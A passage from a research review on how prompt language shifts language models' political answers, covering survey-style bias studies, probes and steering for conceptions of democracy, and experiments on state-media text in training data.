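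All eight models agreed with the statements more in Mandarin than in English, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 2.73 to 3.87, crossing the midpoint of 3.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 2.03 to 2.20. These scores measure approval of authority and discipline, not what a model means by democracy.

In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) compared the effect of language with that of an assigned nationality. They gave 15 models the Political Compass Test in up to 33 languages. They also gave it in English with 50 assigned nationalities, using openings such as "As a French citizen". The test places each set of answers on an economic and a social scale, both from −10 to 10. For each model, the researchers averaged its positions across languages and measured how far its position in each language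 was from that average. They did the same for nationalities.

The average distance was 3.15 points for languages and 1.24 for nationalities. In a further comparison, switching from English to another language with the nationality held fixed produced a significant change in 19 of 30 tests, while adding a nationality with the language held fixed did so in 11.

Some of this difference may reflect how well the models could process the questions. The nationality prompts were all in English, while the others relied on machine translation and on each model's ability in the language. No model completed the test in more than 28 of the 33 languages, and in Thai every model answered "strongly disagree" to everything. The models' average positions were also closer to the centre when the language varied, as one would expect if some answers were close to random.

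Poor understanding of the prompt's language probably doesn't fully explain the change in answers, because larger models, which usually handle more languages well, tended to change their answers more than smaller ones. Even so, the finding that language matters more than nationality is more reliable than the claim that it matters two and a half times as much.

Other researchers have found almost no language effect. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó asked models whether they agreed with statements from voting advice websites. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the study used 239 statements in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian and found very few significant differences between languages. In their own tests, GPT-5.2 was 1.7 points further left on the economic scale in French than in English.

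The two studies may disagree because Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that passed their robustness tests. Removing models whose answers change easily probably also removes some of those most affected by language. The similarity of Western European languages is probably a weaker explanation, because both studies included English, French and Spanish. The studies also used different statements, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that changing the questionnaire can alter the size of a shift and sometimes its direction.

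Han and Liu gave models 260 World Values Survey questions in the survey's own translations, so each model got the wording that people had answered in that language. Overall, the answers grouped by language more than by model, so different companies' models gave more similar answers in English than the same model gave in English and Chinese. The measured gap between languages may be too small, because the survey left out some sensitive questions in mainland China, and Han and Liu also left them out of their simplified Chinese prompts.

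Han and Liu also put short arguments before some questions. Conservative arguments moved the models' answers most in English, and liberal ones moved them most in simplified Chinese. A comparison made with neutral prompts may therefore not hold once a user starts arguing for a position.

Most of the 260 questions measure endorsement of things like religion, work or immigration. The few questions about what is essential to democracy are relevant to the default reading, but Han and Liu combined them with the rest when they compared languages.

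### Slanted text about democracy

Amayuelas and colleagues studied what models write instead of giving them questionnaires. For each combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, they asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to score where the neutral ones fell between them. They therefore compared a model's neutral text in Thai only with the same model's arguments in Thai.

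Language and its interaction with the topic accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in slant, compared with 12% for everything to do with the model. The effect of language was strongest on democracy, where it explained 11.4% of all the variation, and weakest on renewable energy, at 2.8%. Democracy also had the widest gap between any two languages.

Only 12% of the total variation was systematic, and the other 88% came from differences among the ten prompts within each combination. Comparing one neutral passage in Arabic with one in Japanese would therefore reveal very little about the two languages, because the pattern appears only in averages over many passages.

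The study's results on democracy are also weaker evidence of what a model means by the word than they might seem. Each democracy prompt named one of five aspects: elections, human rights, the rule of law, civil liberties or political participation. All five belong to the electoral, liberal or participatory conceptions, so a guardianship conception had little chance to appear in a model's Chinese answers. The prompts largely fixed the conception, and the study measured how far supposedly neutral text leaned towards "democratic governance", which is closer to endorsement of democracy than to its meaning.

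### Praise for leaders and governments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also measured how favourably a model rated the leaders of 197 countries. They wrote 39 questions, such as one on approval of a leader's handling of the economy, and converted the answers to a score from −1 to 1. They used V-Dem data to classify the leaders as democratic or authoritarian.

On average, the eight models rated both authoritarian and democratic leaders more favorably in Mandarin than in English. The score for authoritarian leaders rose from −0.07 to 0.10 and the score for democratic leaders from 0.11 to 0.21, so the democratic leaders' advantage shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. It shrank in six models and grew slightly in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta, though Grok and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused so many questions that their scores are less reliable.

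The rise for authoritarian leaders equals about a quarter of a point on the original four-point scale. More than half of it could come from a general tendency to give warmer answers in Mandarin, since democratic leaders also gained 0.10. The narrower gap between the two groups is therefore better evidence of a political difference than the higher scores.

When the researchers asked for role models from 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics, authoritarian figures made up 35.9% of the politicians named in English and 42.0% in Mandarin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, named Fidel Castro as a Cuban role model. The test with a definition suggests that what looks like favourability partly reflects how a model understands "role model", which can mean little more than a famous leader.

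Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated three factors that many studies mix: the prompt language, the country asked about and the country where developers built the model. They collected 30 political issues about the United States and 30 about China from news reports, then asked two American and two Chinese models to write about them in realistic tasks, such as drafting a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. Another model classified each text by how positive or critical it was about the issue. The table gives the percentage of texts that were mostly or entirely critical.

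| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.7 | 32.6 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 27.1 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.4 |

All four models in the table were less critical on Chinese issues when they wrote in Chinese. On American issues, the Chinese models became more critical in Chinese, while the American models became slightly less critical overall, though more critical on some individual issues. Lim and Röttger's conclusion that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States therefore holds in full only for the Chinese models.

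The average effect of language, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.066, and the average effect of the model's origin was 0.056. These effects are close enough in size that neither factor can substitute for the other. Both numbers measure favourability, not how a model interprets a political word by default.

### Assuming a country's rules

The study that comes closest to measuring a default reading is about law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese that named no country, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression". A bilingual researcher recorded which country's rules each answer described, or whether it compared several countries or stayed general.

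When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models, including the three from China, showed the same pattern.

These figures depend partly on the instruction. Without it, about 24% of the English answers used American rules, while about 51% of the Chinese answers used Chinese rules. Most of the other English answers compared countries or were general. Adding the instruction tripled the share of English answers that used American rules but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers that used Chinese rules. In ordinary use, these models seem much more likely to assume China when someone writes in Chinese than to assume the United States when someone writes in English.

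This is a default, because the model supplies something the user left out, but it isn't necessarily a default reading of "freedom". A model that describes China's rules on speech in Chinese and America's in English may be inferring the user's location from the language, and may be using the same conception of freedom in both cases. A researcher could test this by stating the user's location in every prompt. If the Chinese and English answers then describe the same law in the same terms, the original difference came from the inferred location. If the English answer still treats the law as a limit on government and the Chinese answer treats it as a balance between rights and duties, the model may be using a different conception of freedom in each language.

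Guessing a user's country from the language of the prompt can do harm. Someone in Toronto who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance needs Canadian rules, and an answer about China might send them to the wrong office.

Language can also affect how a model reasons outside politics. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study in which Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang compared OpenAI's GPT with ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. When prompted in Chinese, both models gave more weight to group ties and to the context of a person's behaviour than they did in English. When asked to pick an insurance slogan, GPT favoured "your future" in English and "your family's future" in Chinese. Telling either model in English to take the role of a Chinese person produced a similar shift, which is another reason to vary nationality separately from language.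 The study measured cultural style, not how a model reads a political word by default, whether it endorses the idea or how favourably it treats a government. A model that stresses group ties might be more inclined to a communal idea of justice, but the study did not test this.

### When scores for democracy stay the same

Some newer results seem to contradict the finding that language matters most for democracy. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* tested a larger and a smaller model from each of two families, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, in four languages. The models scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times in each language. Arabic prompts generally lowered scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised scores for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality were comparatively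 stable.

Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 11 models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested. The main difference is what the researchers measured. A score for the bare word "democracy" measures endorsement, so it could stay the same even if a model meant competitive elections in English and benevolent leaders in Chinese. Amayuelas and colleagues measured the slant of whole passages about named aspects of democracy, which can differ more between languages than a single score for a popular word.

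Changing the language of the prompt affected some measures of GPT-5.4 more than others. Its scores for democracy were comparatively stable, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that its positions on real Swiss ballot proposals barely changed. But Wang and Suresh found that it used American rules in 25% of its answers in English and in none of its answers in Chinese. A model's policy positions can therefore stay stable across languages while its assumptions about what a prompt leaves open change.

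Songhori's results fit this explanation. Translating the prompts into the language most closely associated with each country had little effect on the scores for state and society. The prompts included fixed scoring rules, which left less to the models' interpretation. This resembles the control with a definition, but the study had no version without the rules, so the results can't show that the rules kept the scores stable.

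The results on endorsement conflict, and differences in what the studies measured can't explain why. Helwe and colleagues found large shifts on the Political Compass Test, Weeber and colleagues found almost none on voting advice statements, and the Swiss study found shifts in Mistral and Llama but hardly any in GPT-5.4 and Claude. The shifts in the Swiss study did not match the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, so prompting a model in a language doesn't reliably bring its answers closer to the views of the people who speak it.

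It is also unclear whether the problem shrinks as models improve. In the test of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, the two larger models varied slightly more between languages than the smaller ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Companies have since released stronger models, and these results may not hold for them.

None of these studies compares how one model defines democracy in different languages, or whether it calls the same unnamed country democratic in each. The evidence that language changes endorsement and favourability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes the default reading. A first test might not need new answers, because Han and Liu have already asked each model 300 times, in more than one language, what is essential to democracy. They could report the average rating of free elections separately for each language.

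## Looking for the meaning inside the model

A model's answers don't always show why it gave them. It might call the one-party state undemocratic because it treats elections as essential, or because post-training taught it to criticise such states. When researchers can download a model, they can also examine the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence and check whether these differ between conceptions of democracy. This approach grew out of older work on single words.

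### Words as lists of numbers

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program works through a large collection of text and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar company have similar vectors. Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. The formula gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

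Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each: (3, 4) for "democracy", (4, 3) for "stability" and (0, 5) for "chaos". All three have length 5. The similarity of "democracy" to "stability" is (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96, and its similarity to "chaos" is (0 + 20)/25, or 0.80. In this collection, "democracy" is closer to "stability" than to "chaos" by 0.16.

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, made this comparison with real vectors of 300 numbers. One set came from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015. The other came from Baidu Baike, a much larger Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. For each topic, Yang and Roberts scored a group of related words by their average similarity to positive words minus their average similarity to negative ones. They first used words for stability and chaos, which feature in Chinese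 propaganda, and then a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows the difference between the two encyclopedias' scores in standard deviations. A negative number means that the topic's words lean more towards the negative words in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

| Topic | Stability or chaos | Praise or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
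| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

Words about freedom were closer to "chaos" in Baidu Baike, but they were not closer to negative words overall. The first figure for elections could be due to chance. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the gaps may reflect other differences between the encyclopedias as well as censorship.

They then used each set of vectors to train programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. The best program was about equally accurate with either set (83% and 82%), but programs trained on Baidu Baike's vectors rated headlines about freedom and democracy somewhat more negatively.

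These results show whether "democracy" has good or bad associations, which is closer to endorsement than to meaning. Researchers could use the same formula to measure meaning by replacing "stability" and "chaos" with one list of words about ballots and opposition parties and another about consultation and people's livelihoods. They could then see which list is closer to "democracy" in each encyclopedia.

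In a University of Gothenburg project, Stefan Dahlberg, Sofia Axelsson and Sören Holmberg studied which words people use in the same way as "democracy". They trained word vectors on news and social media from 2015 to 2017, then collected the nearest neighbours of "democracy" in 114 combinations of language and country. In Protestant Europe, the neighbours often concerned equality and free speech. In the English-speaking West, they were more often names of ideologies, such as socialism and capitalism, and in sub-Saharan Africa they included peace and unity.

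A near neighbour isn't necessarily part of a word's meaning. "Dictatorship" was among the most common neighbours of "democracy", because both words name systems of rule and fit into the same sentences. The researchers also couldn't establish whose views the online text represented.

Both studies are also limited by having only one vector per word in each collection. If half the writers use "democracy" to mean elections and half to mean guardianship, the vector blends the two. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) avoids this by using BERT, an early language model, to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a disputed word in recorded British speech. It then groups the occurrences by context.

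### How to probe for a conception

Current models also compute a new vector for each word in its context, and they do so repeatedly. Llama-3-8B, for example, passes text through 32 layers of calculation, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Using one to look for rival conceptions would take six steps:

1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in the conception, such as "The town is democratic because residents can vote the council out" and "The town is democratic because the council finds out what residents need".
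2. Give the sentences to the model and record its activity at every layer. The recording should come from the end of the sentence, because these models read from left to right and have no information at "democratic" about the words that follow.
3. Fit a linear classifier on most of the pairs. It gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum says which conception the sentence expresses. Together the weights define a direction in the model's activity.
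4. Test the classifier on sentences it has not seen, preferably by other writers and on other topics.
5. Test it in a second language without retraining it.
6. Add a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it answers a new question, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call this steering.

Success in the first five steps would show that the model distinguishes the two conceptions, but not which one it uses by default. To find out, a researcher would apply the probe to prompts that don't specify either one, such as a request for a paragraph on why democracy matters.

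No published study appears to have probed a language model for rival conceptions of democracy, freedom or justice. The closest experiments probe for a single conception of democracy or for a position on the left-right political spectrum.

### A probe for one conception of democracy

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect four ideas, including democracy. GPT-4o wrote 10,270 short examples for democracy, in pairs. Both examples in a pair followed the sentence structure of the same passage from an old book, but only one implied democracy. The researchers removed pairs that contained "democracy" or "democratic", so the probe had to detect the idea without the word.

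Probes at layer 15 were 96% accurate for Llama-3-8B, 94% for Gemma-2-2B and 95% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 50% for guessing. Even small models therefore distinguish text that implies democracy from text that doesn't.

However, the researchers defined democracy in advance as a system in which power belongs to the people, directly or through elected representatives, with equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders. The contrasting examples had nothing to do with democracy, so the probe didn't need to distinguish this conception of democracy from rival ones. One example of democracy describes a council member with "an authority derived from the people's trust", which a supporter of guardianship could also accept. The probe's high accuracy doesn't show whether it responds to elections, consultation or civic life in general.

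The researchers have released the examples, so someone could easily retrain the probe and apply it to descriptions of the one-party state, with and without competitive elections. If the probe's output stayed high without elections, it would be detecting something broader than electoral democracy.

### Left and right

More researchers have looked for political positions. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and trained a probe on each head to predict the politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on votes in Congress.

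| Model | Layer of the best probe | Correlation for politicians | Correlation for news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 15 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 16 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Vicuna-7b | 24 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The last column shows the results of the 32 best probes when applied, without retraining, to statements in the name of 400 news outlets. The results are good evidence that the probes found something more general than a list of politicians' scores. More flexible, non-linear probes did little or no better, which suggests that political position corresponds roughly to a single direction.

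Shifting the activity along that direction also changed the political slant of the text the models wrote. The size of the shift correlated with the slant at 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models.

The effect was weaker for free speech than for immigration or abortion. Kim, Evans and Schein suggest this is because people hold a narrower range of positions on free speech. Alternatively, liberals and conservatives may both praise free speech but mean different things by it, which a rating of political slant could easily miss.

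The direction is also partly specific to American politics. For 411 parties outside the United States, the correlation in Llama fell to 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand but negative in some countries. Even where the direction works, it indicates which side a text resembles, not what the text means by a word. An American liberal and an American conservative can disagree about taxes but both define democracy by competitive elections.

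Later work has found similar patterns in newer models. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that left, centre and right texts about globalisation and the economy fall roughly in order along one direction at layer 28 of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix different concepts, so they use several dimensions instead. Contested words need at least as much care, because someone who thinks justice requires equal shares and someone who thinks it requires priority for the worst off could both be on the left.

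The closest study on justice is Asghari and Bialy's *Triangles, Justice, and AI Testing Large Language Models’ Comprehension of Political Ideologies*, which examines models' answers rather than their internals. Asghari and Bialy had seven models apply Rawls's and Nozick's theories to a story about sentient geometric shapes. One model did this well, while others gave confused or generic answers. Asghari and Bialy suggest that models may have internal conceptual maps, but good answers alone can't establish that. Their task could provide sentences for a probe, since it applies two conceptions of justice to the same story.

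Training material for a probe also exists for democracy. *Using multilingual language technology to classify open-ended survey responses* (2026) uses answers about democracy from people in ten countries. Human coders had already sorted some of these answers by a fixed scheme. A probe trained on such answers would rely less on text another model generated to represent how people talk about democracy.

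### Whether languages share a concept

If a probe trained on English sentences also worked in Chinese, the model would represent the difference between the conceptions in much the same way in both languages. Research on simpler concepts makes this plausible. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that in LLaMA-3.2-1B the early layers process language-specific features, the middle layers represent meaning in a language-neutral form, and the late layers prepare output in a particular language.

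The same pattern appeared when the model completed "The best dish is...", even though it named foods that suited the language of the prompt. So a model can give different answers in different languages even when the languages share a middle phase. For electoral and guardianship democracy, a model could use the same representation of each in English and Chinese, yet default to the electoral meaning in English and the guardianship meaning in Chinese.

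Sharing between languages seems to increase as models improve. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compared successive generations of models and found that those that handled many languages better shared a larger proportion of their neurons (individual computing units) between languages. But *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that sharing between languages as different as English and Chinese depends heavily on a model's training, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

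Emotion words are probably a better guide to "democracy" than food words, because their meanings, like that of "democracy", vary between cultures. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) studied emotion words in Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Related words from different languages grouped together, but each language's words, analysed separately, also formed some groups particular to that language. If political words behave similarly, a model's meanings of *minzhu* and "democracy" would overlap but not be identical.

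A shared form might also favour one language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models convert other languages into English to reason, but that a Chinese version of Llama reasons mainly in Chinese. A model that reasons in English might interpret *minzhu* through the English word "democracy". However, the evidence depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared probes that identify which language a model's internal activity would produce as text with probes that identify which language's typical activity it resembles. The two kinds sometimes identified different languages for the same activity.

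Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity, gives more direct evidence that languages share political directions. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used it to reliably move models' answers towards other ideological positions in several languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reduced political bias more consistently across languages by first aligning the languages in a shared space and then applying a single direction. Neither result shows that the languages share a conception of democracy, because an ideological position is different from a conception of democracy.

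A probe for conceptions could also seem to fail in a second language even though it still distinguishes them. Suppose a probe trained in English gives electoral sentences 0.9 and guardianship sentences 0.3, with a cut-off of 0.5. In Chinese it gives them 0.4 and 0.1. All the Chinese sentences fall below the cut-off, so the accuracy is 50%, although the probe still ranks every pair correctly. A Chinese prompt that doesn't specify a conception and scores 0.35 would look like guardianship on the English scale, but its score is close to that of the Chinese electoral sentences. Researchers should therefore compare scores within each language.

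If the ranking fails too, researchers can train a second probe on Chinese sentences. If that probe succeeds, it would suggest that the model distinguishes the conceptions in both languages but represents the difference differently in each.

### What a probe may find instead

A probe uses any difference between the two sets of sentences that helps it to separate them. If the electoral sentences mention ballots and the guardianship sentences mention clinics, it can succeed by detecting the topic. Here are the main risks and a control for each:

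| What the probe may have found | Control |
|---|---|
| Topic or vocabulary | Write about every topic under both conceptions, and test on new topics |
| Tone | Include praise and criticism under both conceptions |
| Language | Use both conceptions equally often in each language |
| Chance patterns in the training sentences | Shuffle the labels, and try a much smaller probe |
| Information the model doesn't use | Steer the model, and compare the effect with that of a random direction |

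A probe can reach high accuracy from vocabulary alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe for ambition on the average of the word vectors in each example, taken before the model had processed the words in context, and it was 87% accurate. To show that it detects more than vocabulary, a probe for conceptions should clearly outperform one trained on such averages.

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe detects the concept or only the topic. When Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, which shows that the original probes hadn't just memorised arbitrary labels. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to the topic as well as to the concept, so accuracy would also have fallen if the original probes had detected only the topic.

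Researchers need a separate test to check whether a probe has learned the tone of sentences rather than the conceptions of democracy in them. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish electoral democracy from guardianship, using sentences that praise the first and criticise the second, and it scores 95%. The researcher then tests it on sentences that criticise electoral democracy and praise guardianship. A probe that had learned the conceptions would still score near 95%, while one that had learned tone would get nearly every sentence wrong.

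Even if a probe detects the right distinction, the model may not use that information in its answer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, some attention heads in the late layers predicted politicians' positions almost as well as the best heads. Yet when Kim, Evans and Schein steered only layers 22 to 32, the political slant of the text hardly changed (correlation −0.02, compared with 0.54 for the earlier layers).

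Steering at late layers may fail because the relevant information has already moved elsewhere in the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar drop in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding concept vectors at layers 1 to 10 scored 0.40 on a measure of how far they changed the answers, compared with 0.002 at layers 21 to 30. A failure to steer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses the distinction, and researchers should try several layers.

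Successful steering can mislead too. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) questions the common assumption that a concept corresponds to one stable direction, and asks what steering actually changes. Large shifts also damage the text. Beyond the range that Kim, Evans and Schein used in their main experiments, fewer than 40% of responses were coherent.

The unnamed countries described earlier would provide a more specific test. Suppose a model without steering calls a country with no competitive elections a democracy 20% of the time if welfare is good and 6% if it is poor. If steering towards guardianship raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second near 6%, it has increased the effect of good welfare on whether the model calls a country a democracy. If both figures rise by 40 points, the steering has probably just made the model more likely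 to answer "yes".

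## Tracing an interpretation to the training text

A successful probe shows that a model distinguishes two conceptions of democracy, but not where it learned to apply one of them by default. The default could come from pretraining text, post-training or both. Companies publish little about either, so researchers have searched public collections of text, trained small models themselves and looked for similar patterns in commercial models.

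Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did all three in *State media control influences large language models*. The *Nature* article reports six studies of whether governments that control the press also influence what models write. The studies mainly measure favourability, but one example is also relevant to the meaning of democracy.

### State media in the training text

The researchers began with text that the Chinese state had certainly influenced. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

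About 3.1 million of the 190 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Pages about football or the weather matched at about that rate, but 3% to 24% of pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

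There were 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies from anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages on its own site. When the researchers searched for text that overlapped with Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large. A match doesn't show that a page agrees with the state, because a foreign newspaper that quotes a scripted article at length could also match.

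Companies might remove state-coordinated media from their data before training. To check, the researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially distinctive of this media, gave five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each and asked them to continue. The models closely reproduced the endings of between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, rates at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Their training data therefore probably included the state's wording, but a model can complete a slogan about democracy without applying the slogan's meaning of democracy in other answers.

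### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date;
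- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that matched state-coordinated media.

Every version then received the same English post-training, so differences between them come from the added pretraining text. GPT-4o compared the versions' answers to 144 Chinese prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 model that received the post-training but no added pretraining text.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Some of the gap between Chinese and English answers in commercial models might therefore remain even if developers removed every scripted article.

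The researchers illustrate the change with four answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese.

| Text added to Llama 2 | Is China an autocracy? | What the answer says about the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The central government holds concentrated power |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes | It is a unitary system led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No | It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
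| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy, and the reason it gave resembles the official doctrine of whole-process people's democracy. Its interpretation of "democracy" had changed along with its tone, since a model could become more favourable to China and still call it an autocracy. The model trained on ordinary web pages, which were also in Chinese, still called China an autocracy, so the language of the added text can't explain the changed answer in this example.

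However, the researchers chose this one question as an illustration and did not count how often the versions called China democratic. The answer also gives no standard that China could fail to meet. The model may have learned a general conception of democracy, or only that Chinese texts about China's political system tend to include the word "democratic".

Asking about unnamed countries would help distinguish these explanations. If the model trained on scripted news also began to call an unnamed one-party state democratic, but only when its government served people well, its standard for democracy would have changed. If it still called that state undemocratic, it would have learned a claim about China. Waight and colleagues chose a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a university laboratory could repeat the training and ask these questions.

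The figure of almost 80% is also not an estimate of how much scripted news affects ChatGPT. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the scripted articles last, and recent training text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. All the added documents were scripted, compared with less than 2% of those in CulturaX. On the other hand, a commercial model may be trained on millions of such pages instead of a few thousand. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but no one outside the companies can run it on a commercial model's full training data.

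### The same pattern in commercial models

The added articles changed Llama's answers most in Chinese, but they affected its English answers too. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should also portray China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell the original language.

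The assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China and 52.8% of those about other subjects, which is close to chance. A general tendency to write more warmly in Chinese therefore can't explain the result for China. That result is easier to interpret than the higher Mandarin scores that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found for both democratic and authoritarian leaders.

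The researchers also used models as judges. GPT-4o judged answers from GPT-3.5 and itself, and Claude Opus judged answers from Claude Sonnet and itself. The Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In each pair, the percentage was higher for the bigger model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

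The researchers found the same gap with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of political requests from that collection, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were for information or an opinion. People who never used the model could therefore still read its wording.

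The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so most text in that language probably comes from one media system. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its national language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

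Countries with and without a free press also differ in wealth, education and how much people write online, so this correlation alone can't establish the cause. Part of the pattern may come from critical journalism in free countries as well as propaganda elsewhere. For some models, answers about the governments of countries with the freest press were less favourable in the national language than in English.

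Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training text best explains all six together. This argument is strong for favourability but much weaker for a change in the meaning of democracy, which depends on a single example from the Llama experiment.

### Results from newer models

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers explain that their paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and that companies had retired most of the models in it by the time it came out. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on newer models, covering memorised phrases, Chinese and English answers, and the 37 countries, and published the results on a website.

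*Model Audit*, a page on that site, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. The researchers now used six models instead of one to judge each pair of answers, and excluded any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, so the results for these two cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

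The gap between a model's answers in two languages can be a poor measure of influence. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a Chinese prompt was more favourable to China than its English answer in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the official term. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language. In these comparisons, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

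A model that used the official conception of democracy in every language would show no gap. It also might not have learned that conception from news articles. Chinese law restricts what public AI services may generate, so DeepSeek may have trained its model to use official terms.

*Memorization Evidence* also reports that newer models completed more of the state's phrases, though some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 64. The scoring also accepted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. These changes have less effect on comparisons of phrases within one model, and the newer models still completed state phrases more often than general web phrases.

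*Cross-National Audit* reports that the pattern across 37 countries also held. GPT-5.5's results are more informative because it refused only 2.5% of those questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third.

### Simplified and traditional characters

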